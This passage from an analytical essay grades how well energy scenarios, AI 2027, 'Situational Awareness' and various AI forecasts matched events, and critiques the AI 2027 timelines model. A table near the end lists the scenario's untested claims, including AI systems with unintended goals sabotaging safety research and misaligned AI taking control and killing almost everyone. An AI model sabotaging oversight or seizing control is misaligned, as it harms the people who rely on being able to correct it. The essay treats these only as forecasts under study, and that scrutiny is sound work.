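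Granger Morgan and David Keith criticised this approach in the journal *Climatic Change* in 2008. They argued that detailed storylines make readers overconfident, for much the same reasons as in the Linda experiments, and hide other ways of reaching the same emissions. Readers end up judging the story, when their decision depends on the level of emissions. Suppose a storyline reaches high emissions because countries stop trading with one another and burn their own coal. A reader who finds that convincing will probably overestimate the chance of high emissions. A reader who thinks trade will continue may dismiss high emissions altogether, although a booming world economy could produce them too.

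Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the IPCC scenarios, had already defended leaving probabilities out of them in 2001. They were replying in *Nature* to the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who had warned that users would make up their own probabilities if the scenarios gave none. They argued that scientists get probabilities from repeated observations, but the future happens only once and depends on people's choices, so a probability for a social scenario would look more scientific than it was.

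The case for not assigning probabilities to scenarios seems partly right. A government deciding whether to tax carbon should not begin with a forecast of its own decision. The record of American energy forecasts also gives this view some support. Energy use in 2000 was lower than almost any forecaster in the 1970s had considered plausible, so if those forecasters had published probabilities, they would probably have been badly overconfident.

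But an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall has to weigh high emissions against low ones. If the experts won't give weights, the engineer has to guess, and usually knows less than they do. Forecasters also give useful probabilities for elections and wars that will happen only once, and others can check them by scoring many such forecasts together. Most of the disagreement goes away if the probabilities apply to ranges of an outcome, such as emissions in 2050, and depend on the choice the reader is making. An expert could say, "If your government taxes carbon, there is a 30% chance that emissions will be above this level." The stories can then illustrate the range without anyone assigning each one a probability.

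### Why there is no overall score

These cases don't support an overall success rate for scenarios, such as one in 20. Most of the scenarios came without probabilities, so they can't be given a Brier score. When someone publishes four contrasting futures, they can always cite the one that came closest, while critics can cite the other three. Reviewers also have to decide what counts as close. Red was right about demand but wrong about coal, and a reviewer who cared only about power stations would have ranked it with the rest.

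The successes that people remember are also a selected sample. If each of 80 scenarios has only a 2% chance of matching actual demand by luck, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%. One near-hit among the British scenarios is roughly what luck alone could produce. Lovins's total is more impressive, because he chose it when most official projections were at least a third higher, but people still quote it partly because it came true. Other low projections from the 1970s, some well below his, are much less famous.

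A sample of past scenarios can also be biased toward failures. Gharde and colleagues were looking for lessons about ambition, and dull scenarios that were roughly right about some minor fuel would not have given them any. For a fair count, someone would need to list the scenarios, the quantities to check and the margins of error before the outcomes were known.

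## How AI scenarios have compared with events

AI scenarios have a much shorter record than energy scenarios, but parts of it are easier to check. Kokotajlo and his coauthors attached dates and figures to many of their claims, and *What 2026 looks like*, his first scenario, covers a period that is almost over.

### The 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *AI 2027* lists the scenario's main successes as predicting chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering; inference scaling, in which a model gives better answers by using more computing power on each question; sweeping export controls on AI chips; and training runs that cost $100 million. One reader who revisited the scenario in 2025 added that Kokotajlo had also correctly predicted some failures,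 such as startups whose products did not quite work and AI systems that had trouble acting on their own.

The best-known miss is persuasion. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared in 2021.

Kokotajlo and his coauthors also say that he got "many things wrong", but a list of successes without a matching list of errors doesn't give a success rate. It is unclear how unusual his views were, since he recalls that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the scenario seemed about right when it came out. His advantage over the public may have come mostly from watching the right trends when few others did and extending them in a simple way, which he considers the best way to make unusually good predictions. That deserves credit, but it will be harder to repeat now that investors and governments watch the same trends.

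Kokotajlo regards *AI 2027* as more speculative than his 2021 scenario, in which he extended ordinary progress and asked how society would react. *AI 2027* takes the same approach for about two years, and then AI systems start improving AI faster and faster.

### How to measure a scenario's pace

To compare *AI 2027* with events, its authors use a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as predicted.

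There are two simple ways to calculate a multiplier. The first is to divide the actual change by a given date by the predicted change. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software problems, the best score was 72% at the time of the forecast. The forecast for mid-2025 was 85%, a gain of 13 points, but the best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points. The multiplier is 2.5 ÷ 13, or about 0.19.

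The second compares how long it took to reach the same level. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out on 3 April 2025. The authors had the leading company reach $500 billion in June, and OpenAI did so by October. Depending on which days in June and October one picks, that gives a multiplier between about 0.3 and 0.5. (Lifland puts the team's own figure at 44%.)

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) was the authors' first full check, in February 2026. Some of the results were:

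| | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Size of the largest training run | Growing quickly | Probably little larger than GPT-4.5's, from February 2025 |

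Overall, the authors put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, but that figure depends a good deal on how they averaged. Seven of their 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They instead averaged within each category and then across the categories, which gives 58 to 66%.

The gap shows how much the seven computing predictions affect the simple average. If they averaged 95%, for example, the other eight must have averaged only about 58% to give a mean of 75%. The authors prefer the lower figure because they are mainly unsure what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, rather than how much computing power companies will have. This seems reasonable, and they deserve credit for choosing the less flattering method. But averaging within categories also hides differences. Revenue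 and valuation together averaged 80%, and valuation was at 44%, so revenue must have been at about 116%.

The score for a multiplier also depends on the starting point. The worst score in February, about 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. After publication, the authors had decided that AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had thought. To take invented figures, suppose a team believes that AI makes research 1.3 times as fast and predicts 1.6 a year later. It then learns that the first figure was really 1.05 and the latest is 1.35. The multiplier has risen by 0.3, as predicted, but it is only 0.05 above the original estimate of 1.3, or 17% of the predicted rise. The authors think something like this happened. They were wrong about the level, which matters, but the 17% makes them look wrong about the rate of change as well.

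An error in the prediction itself can have a similar effect. The published graph of the length of coding tasks that AI would be able to complete contained a mistake. Actual progress was 66% as fast as on that graph, but 104% as fast as on a corrected version.

In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this period would fall 32 to 51 months after publication, or between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

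This calculation assumes that the whole scenario is delayed in the same proportion. That may be wrong, because in the second half of the scenario each advance in AI speeds up the next. The delay could grow if the early advances come late or never become strong enough to speed up research. Events could catch up with the scenario if AI speeds up research more than it does in the scenario.

The authors also graded the text of the scenario and found most of it on schedule. For example, AI agents that could book a trip or order a meal appeared in mid-2025 and struggled to attract users. Some of these predictions were too easy to be strong evidence of foresight. The authors concede that their account of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. They also predicted that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and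 2024, and they list the episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" as a possible counterexample.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside post from autumn 2025, gave an earlier and slightly more favorable assessment. It judged that nearly everything the scenario predicted for August had happened by the end of September, so the world was about a month behind. Only about five months had passed between the scenario's publication and the end of August, so five months of predicted progress had taken six, a pace of 0.83. At that pace, an event due in December 2027 would happen in mid-2028. The post also notes that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

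### From behind schedule to ahead of it

The second check came in August 2026, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. But AI Futures Project had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It had also begun to estimate separately how much AI speeds up research with public models and with a company's internal ones. Part of the rise from 65% could therefore come from these changes rather than from progress catching up with the scenario.

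The largest error in August was about public salience, or how much AI is on people's minds. The forecasters had chosen a survey to measure it, which showed no increase. They think AI had become much more salient and wonder whether they chose a poor measure. That may well be true, but anyone could say the same about a failed prediction, so they were right to count it as a miss.

The scenario was also wrong about China. In the section "China Wakes Up", set in mid-2026, the Chinese leadership starts to nationalise AI research and sends more than 80% of the country's new AI chips to one enormous site. The authors saw no sign of this. Their prediction about the technology was more accurate. They expected the best Chinese models to be six months behind the American ones, and the actual gap was about seven months.

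For the third check, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic from August to October to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

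Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated an implied speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This figure can be reproduced from METR's central estimate from benchmarks, which was that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it adds about 0.7.

The result surprised the authors, whose model had given it less than a 4% chance three months earlier. During 2025 they had moved their forecasts later than the scenario's dates, and for most of 2026 they moved them earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the first move to earlier dates to faster progress in coding than they had expected. The table shows Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than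 stop using AI to write code.

| Date of forecast | Check on the scenario | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | | Late 2029 |
| February 2026 | About 65% of the pace | 2029 |
| April 2026 | | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | 70 to 90% of the pace | November 2027 |

In November, everyone who wrote the update forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

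The new evidence is METR's estimate. If that estimate is right, the published scenario was closer to the truth about how fast AI would speed up research than the more cautious views its authors adopted after publishing it. Their new forecasts do not themselves confirm the scenario, since they are the same people's opinions about events that have not happened yet.

### How solid is the November estimate?

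METR described its uncertainty as high and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR suggests that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

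The choice affects the comparison with the scenario. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.3.

Comparing that with the story requires a conversion, because the multipliers in *AI 2027* describe only progress in algorithms. *AI 2027* attributes about half of all AI progress to algorithms and the other half to more computing power. An overall speed-up of 1.7 therefore requires algorithms to improve about 2.4 times as fast (the average of 2.4 and 1 is 1.7). In the scenario's January 2027, the latest version of the company's old model could double the speed of algorithmic progress, and its new model can triple it. On this rough conversion, the real world in November was only a month or two ahead of the story. The lead is longer if METR's figure is an average over the past year, because the scenario's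 average over a year is lower than its latest value. If the overall speed-up were 1.3, algorithms would be improving about 1.6 times as fast, and reality would be roughly level with the story or behind it.

Outsiders can't settle this from the evidence, because most of the best evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

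In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) partly checks the estimate against other evidence by working out what a doubling would require. She works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted material. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve about two to three times as fast. Better algorithms depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final estimate is roughly ten times.

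Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to her figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's trial of early-2025 AI tools, experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks computing power for experiments is a likely cause. If Tadepalli is right, AI's share would be lower than 80%, and the lead over *AI 2027* would shrink or disappear.

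Other informed readers drew weaker conclusions. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz already believed that research was speeding up and thought people should have noticed months before. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility.

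The authors' February check makes the November estimate look less secure. In February, reality was furthest behind the prediction about how much AI speeds up research. Nine months later, that was the one prediction on which reality was ahead. AI's contribution may really have grown that fast, but some of the jump may come from the change in method and evidence. The February figure was the authors' own estimate from outside the companies, whereas METR used Anthropic's internal data, most of which outsiders can't see.

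### Two years of "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness". It is an argument rather than a story, but like *AI 2027* it connects rapid progress in AI to a contest between the United States and China. Two years later, a scorecard of eight of its main predictions graded three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge.

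| Prediction | Grade in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Computing power and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | On track |
| Investment in AI heads towards $1 trillion | On track, and faster than predicted |
| Freely downloadable models fall behind, giving American companies a lasting advantage | Wrong |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Open |
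| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives one side a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

METR's report has since made the fifth prediction look more accurate. The prediction graded "wrong" is partly a matter of interpretation. The most capable models are still proprietary, so the prediction holds if Aschenbrenner meant only those. The scorecard's author graded a broader claim because the essay's policy advice depends on it. Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies to guard their models like state secrets, but if anyone can download a model nearly as good three to six months later, secrecy delays others by only a few months.

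The scorecard is one person's judgement, and its author admits that concrete claims are easier to grade than strategic ones. A sample of claims chosen because they are easy to grade will probably favour an essayist who is good at projecting trends.

### What the record supports

The three works were mostly accurate about technology, investment and revenue, but less accurate about how people and institutions would respond. Kokotajlo expected too much from propaganda. He and his coauthors expected the Chinese government to act sooner and the public to pay more attention than either did, and Aschenbrenner underestimated companies that give their models away. Similarly, the forecasts about computers in Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list were much more accurate than the rest.

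This matters because the endings depend heavily on institutions. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can pause because it has a few months' lead. Its authors estimate that the leading American companies were at most two months apart at the end of 2025. That one missed prediction is probably better evidence of whether the hopeful ending could happen than all seven predictions about computing power.

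The correct predictions are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Computing power, test scores, revenue and valuations tend to rise together, so one correct belief, that AI would keep improving quickly, could account for most of the successes. The authors also grade their own predictions. They have been fairly strict so far, but they decide which predictions to keep, how to group them and what counts as close.

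AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and 2026 were also easier to make than its later ones. Its authors say they relied heavily on extending trends in a straight line through the end of 2026, and that their forecast is much less certain after that. They thought events in 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower than in the story. Someone who expects AI to stay useful but never take over research could have predicted much the same for the first two years.

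In an invented example, a reader gives the race ending a 20% chance and thinks a record like this one is 60% likely if that ending is coming and 50% likely if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, which raises the reader's estimate to about 23%. A much higher ratio is hard to justify for predictions on which both sides agreed.

METR's estimate can count for more because people disagreed about it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Suppose a reader gave a 20% chance that AI would take over AI research by the end of 2027, and thinks METR's estimate is four times as likely if it will than if it won't. The chance rises to 50%. If the reader also gives a 30% chance that the race ending follows once AI has taken over research, the chance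 of the ending by that route rises from 6% to 15%. The 30% stays the same because METR studied how fast Anthropic improves its models, not what happens after AI can do the work alone.

Tadepalli argues that people who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI will automate AI research, but doubt that this will quickly produce AI that is better than experts at everything else. They think AI companies will need data from other fields, which may be slow to collect. METR's report gives them little reason to change their minds.

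The detail in *AI 2027* made this checking possible. If *AI 2027* had said only that AI might become dangerous within a few years, nobody could have worked out that it was too optimistic about SWE-bench, slightly too low on revenue and wrong about China. Its authors would also have found it harder to see that their later forecasts had become too cautious. This is a good reason to include dates and figures, although being checkable doesn't make them more likely to be right.

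### The claims that nobody can test yet

As of December 2026, every event that separates the endings of *AI 2027* from a more ordinary future is still ahead.

| Claim | When it happens in the story |
|---|---|
| China steals the leading company's best model | Early 2027 |
| AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence within about a year | 2027 |
| The most advanced systems have goals their developers did not intend, and sabotage safety research | 2027 |
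| Officials and executives see the evidence and race ahead anyway (race ending) | Late 2027 |
| A few months' delay is enough to make the systems safe (slowdown ending) | From late 2027 |
| People hand over control to misaligned AI, which kills almost all of them (race ending) | By 2030 |

Researchers can look for early evidence of some of these claims, for example by studying how current models misbehave. But the claim about sabotage is about systems far more capable than today's, and the claims about officials and executives are about a decision nobody has had to make yet.

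The second claim will probably be the first to get a clear test. If AI takes over AI research in 2027 but then improves only slowly at everything else, *AI 2027* will have predicted the year correctly but not the consequences.

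## How numerical forecasts of AI have done, alone and joined to scenarios

For most of its first 18 months, *AI 2027* predicted faster AI progress than occurred. Many other people gave probabilities or figures for AI progress over roughly the same period, and most of them underestimated it.

### What forecasting tournaments established

Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments are the main reason to take stated probabilities seriously. In the largest, which an American intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and wars. Tetlock and his colleagues found that some people forecast better than others year after year, and that brief training, teamwork and averaging forecasts improved accuracy. They called the best 2% "superforecasters". But most questions closed within about a year, and the political experts in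 Tetlock's earlier study had done little better than chance on events five years away. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, describes superforecasters as accurate "over short time horizons".

In 2022 the institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. So far 38 of the 172 questions have answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI benchmarks:

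| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The questions were far from independent, because language models improving faster than expected was enough to produce all four results. The combined ratio in the experts' favour is therefore probably much closer to that of a single question than to about 65 to 1, the figure from multiplying the four ratios as if the questions were independent.

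Superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts across the 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Applying the lesson of the AI questions to every technology, and expecting each to arrive earlier than forecast, would have made the carbon capture forecast worse.

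Individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, and there was no good evidence that the median of all their forecasts beat it either. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Still, a scenario writer who correctly predicts the growth of computing power may have done no better than extending the current trend would have.

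The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-range views to trust, but it found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. So far, then, short-run accuracy is little help in deciding who is right about how a scenario ends.

### A crowd that expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI at the end of that year. They were close to a natural audience for *AI 2027*. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results:

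| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software problems | 55%, or 72% with a model announced in December 2024 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, or 24% with the same new model | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
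| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers and technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Revenue was almost twice the median forecast, partly because the survey's starting figure was too low. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, when it grew 4.8-fold. Even with a better starting figure, their forecasts would have reached $19.2 billion at most.

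*AI 2027* forecast revenue more accurately than the survey did. Its figure for the leading company was close to OpenAI's actual revenue of about $20 billion, while the survey's median for three companies combined was less than OpenAI earned alone. *AI 2027* had a slight advantage because it came out in April and could use newer figures. Both forecasts were too high for SWE-bench scores and public concern about AI.

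Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but they were no more accurate than the others. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about benchmarks and disagree by decades about AGI. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, are an example, since Erdil thinks benchmark scores are a much poorer guide to progress towards AGI than Lifland does. We therefore can't tell which of them is right about AGI from how well they forecast benchmarks.

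A later comparison of more groups, Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, expecting within six months things that took six to 18. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. But after 18 months of fast progress, the most bullish forecasts will look best whether or not they were well reasoned.

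### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, whose answers the institute compares with those of superforecasters and the public. In a survey wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute defined AGI as commercially available AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's year for AGI as 2050 and the median superforecaster's as 2047.

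Those years, including the median of 2050, assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. The overall chance is therefore roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, although combining the medians of separate answers is only approximate. The chance reaches 50% some years after 2050. In November, by contrast, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The gap is far too wide for different definitions to explain.

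On one near-term question, AI almost reached the panel's forecast within weeks. The panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May 2026, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

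In LEAP's earlier *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution its AI agents had found to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. This one miss fits the pattern, but it proves little, because events with a 10% chance do happen.

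Forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. A forecaster could have expected the Navier–Stokes result and still given a much later date on Metaculus, because journals take a long time to publish.

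### How the *AI 2027* timelines model worked

The *AI 2027* team published a numerical model with its story. It forecast when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods works like this:

1. Start with the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success, which METR's data put at about 15 minutes in early 2025.
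2. Choose the length that would correspond to a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years of human work, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks.
3. Choose how fast the length doubles. The central estimate was every 4.5 months. The doublings may all take the same time, which is exponential growth, or each may take 10% less time than the one before, which is faster than exponential ("superexponential").
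4. Add a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap, then shorten the total because AI will speed up research along the way.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs, to get a probability for each date.

The choice of curve matters enormously. Ten doublings turn 15 minutes into 256 hours. At a steady 4.5 months each, they take 45 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, they take

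4.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ÷ (1 − 0.9) ≈ 29 months

An infinite number of doublings takes 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months. On the superexponential curve, AI therefore becomes able to handle tasks of any length in under four years, before the model accounts for AI speeding up research.

The team preferred its second method, which began with a forecast for RE-Bench and added estimates of how long AI would take to cross several gaps between the benchmark and real work. That method used the same curves for part of its forecast.

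### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, objecting mainly that the team had put over 40% of its weight on the superexponential curve with very little argument for it. METR had only 11 data points, and a different curve with the same number of adjustable parameters fitted them just as well. That curve reached tasks of only a few months in 2030, by which time the team's type of curve had already gone to infinity.

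The critique also showed that the model barely responded to how good AI was at the start. The date when the curve goes to infinity depends on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction, but not on the starting length, so changing 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds would leave that date the same.

The team replied about six months later in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* and conceded several errors. The largest concerned how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The team believed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders existed. It had meant to interpolate the *extra* speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier and gave 3.06. Fixing this delayed the median arrival date for a superhuman coder by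 about nine months. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of the team's own, moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

The team kept the curve and now thinks it should have given it more weight. Its main argument is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because there would be no longest task it could do. If AI reaches that level with finite computing power and research, the horizon's growth must become faster than exponential at some point. The team adds that very long tasks rely mostly on planning and correcting one's own mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings of the horizon should be easier.

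This seems a decent argument that the curve bends eventually, but the forecast depended on it bending by about 2027. When Lifland estimated how hard each doubling would be, without looking at what that implied for the model, he expected the bend to become substantial for tasks that take weeks or months. He concluded that the model's curve was "too aggressive at low time horizons", the range AI was in at the time.

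The reply to the objection about starting length is that it should not be changed without also changing the first doubling time. If AI could manage only 7.5 minutes today, it would be at an earlier point on the same curve, where the next doubling takes 5 months rather than 4.5, and the forecast would reach infinity 5 months later. That answers the nanosecond example, but it also confirms how much the forecast depends on two numbers, the first doubling time and the percentage by which each later doubling shortens. If that percentage is 5% instead of 10%, the forecast reaches infinity after 90 months instead of 45, and the original version treated the 10% as certain. Keepin found a similar dependence when he reproduced an expensive energy model with a hand calculator.

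The team agrees that many curves fit the data. It argues more broadly that people have to assume something about timelines when they decide things like whether to start law school, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That may be true for someone who treats the model's date as one rough input, but the argument is weaker for a reader who saw the graphs beside the story and took them as a measurement.

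### Five revisions in about 18 months

| Revision | What changed | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections, 2025 | Errors that critics found | Median for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029 (Lifland's inputs, simpler method) |
| New model, December 2025 | Smaller effect of AI on research before full automation, and slower growth in computing power and staff | Full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than in the original model |
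| April 2026 | Faster doublings and, for Kokotajlo, an easier threshold | About 1.5 years earlier |
| August 2026 | Two further methods added | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains the December version, which has three stages: AI automates coding, then acquires "research taste" (judgement about which experiments to run and what they mean), then improves itself without needing human researchers. The first stage still relies on METR's task lengths. Some inputs come from data, and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

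The move to later dates came more from changes to the model than from news about AI. For example, the original model had ignored that new ideas get harder to find, and had left out computing power for experiments. The authors then adjusted the output by judgement. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found yet. Kokotajlo intuitively expected something like *AI 2027* to happen a year or two late, but he decided that this intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. If METR's estimate is right, his intuition was more accurate than the model.

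In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the task length required for full coding automation from three years to one, because he found a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, so impressive. This input to their forecasting model is therefore a personal judgement, though readers may well agree with it.

By August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that relying on task lengths had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows which length corresponds to full automation. They added a method based on revenue and another based on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the extra speed (the multiple minus 1) doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponds to 20 times as fast. The extra speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. That is 21 months, which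 puts full automation in May 2028. If AI currently made coding only 1.04 times as fast, which he treats as a rough lower bound, full automation would take almost nine doublings and arrive in spring 2030.

All three methods gave similar dates. The authors found this somewhat encouraging, and it is, but the same few people chose the inputs, and the methods share the rest of the model.

In August, before METR's report, Lifland and colleagues had calculated that even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November. Suppose a reader had thought that version and some faster model equally likely to be right, and the faster model had given a 20% chance. If METR's figure of 1.7 is right, the reader should now give Kokotajlo's version no more than about a 17% chance of being the right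 one. METR's wide margin of error weakens this case, but a model that gave so low a probability to a result within a year of its publication was almost certainly too confident about something.

For their new forecast, the authors kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's figure. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those histories is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Discarding runs that don't match the data is a normal way to update a model, but the remaining runs still have the structure that made METR's figure look so unlikely. The authors' explanation of what went wrong is also preliminary.

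### Does the model support the story?

The same people built the model and wrote the story, and they put the same beliefs into both, so the agreement between the two adds little evidence for either. The team has said that it had nearly finished writing *AI 2027* before METR published the task-length data, so those data could not have shaped the plot.

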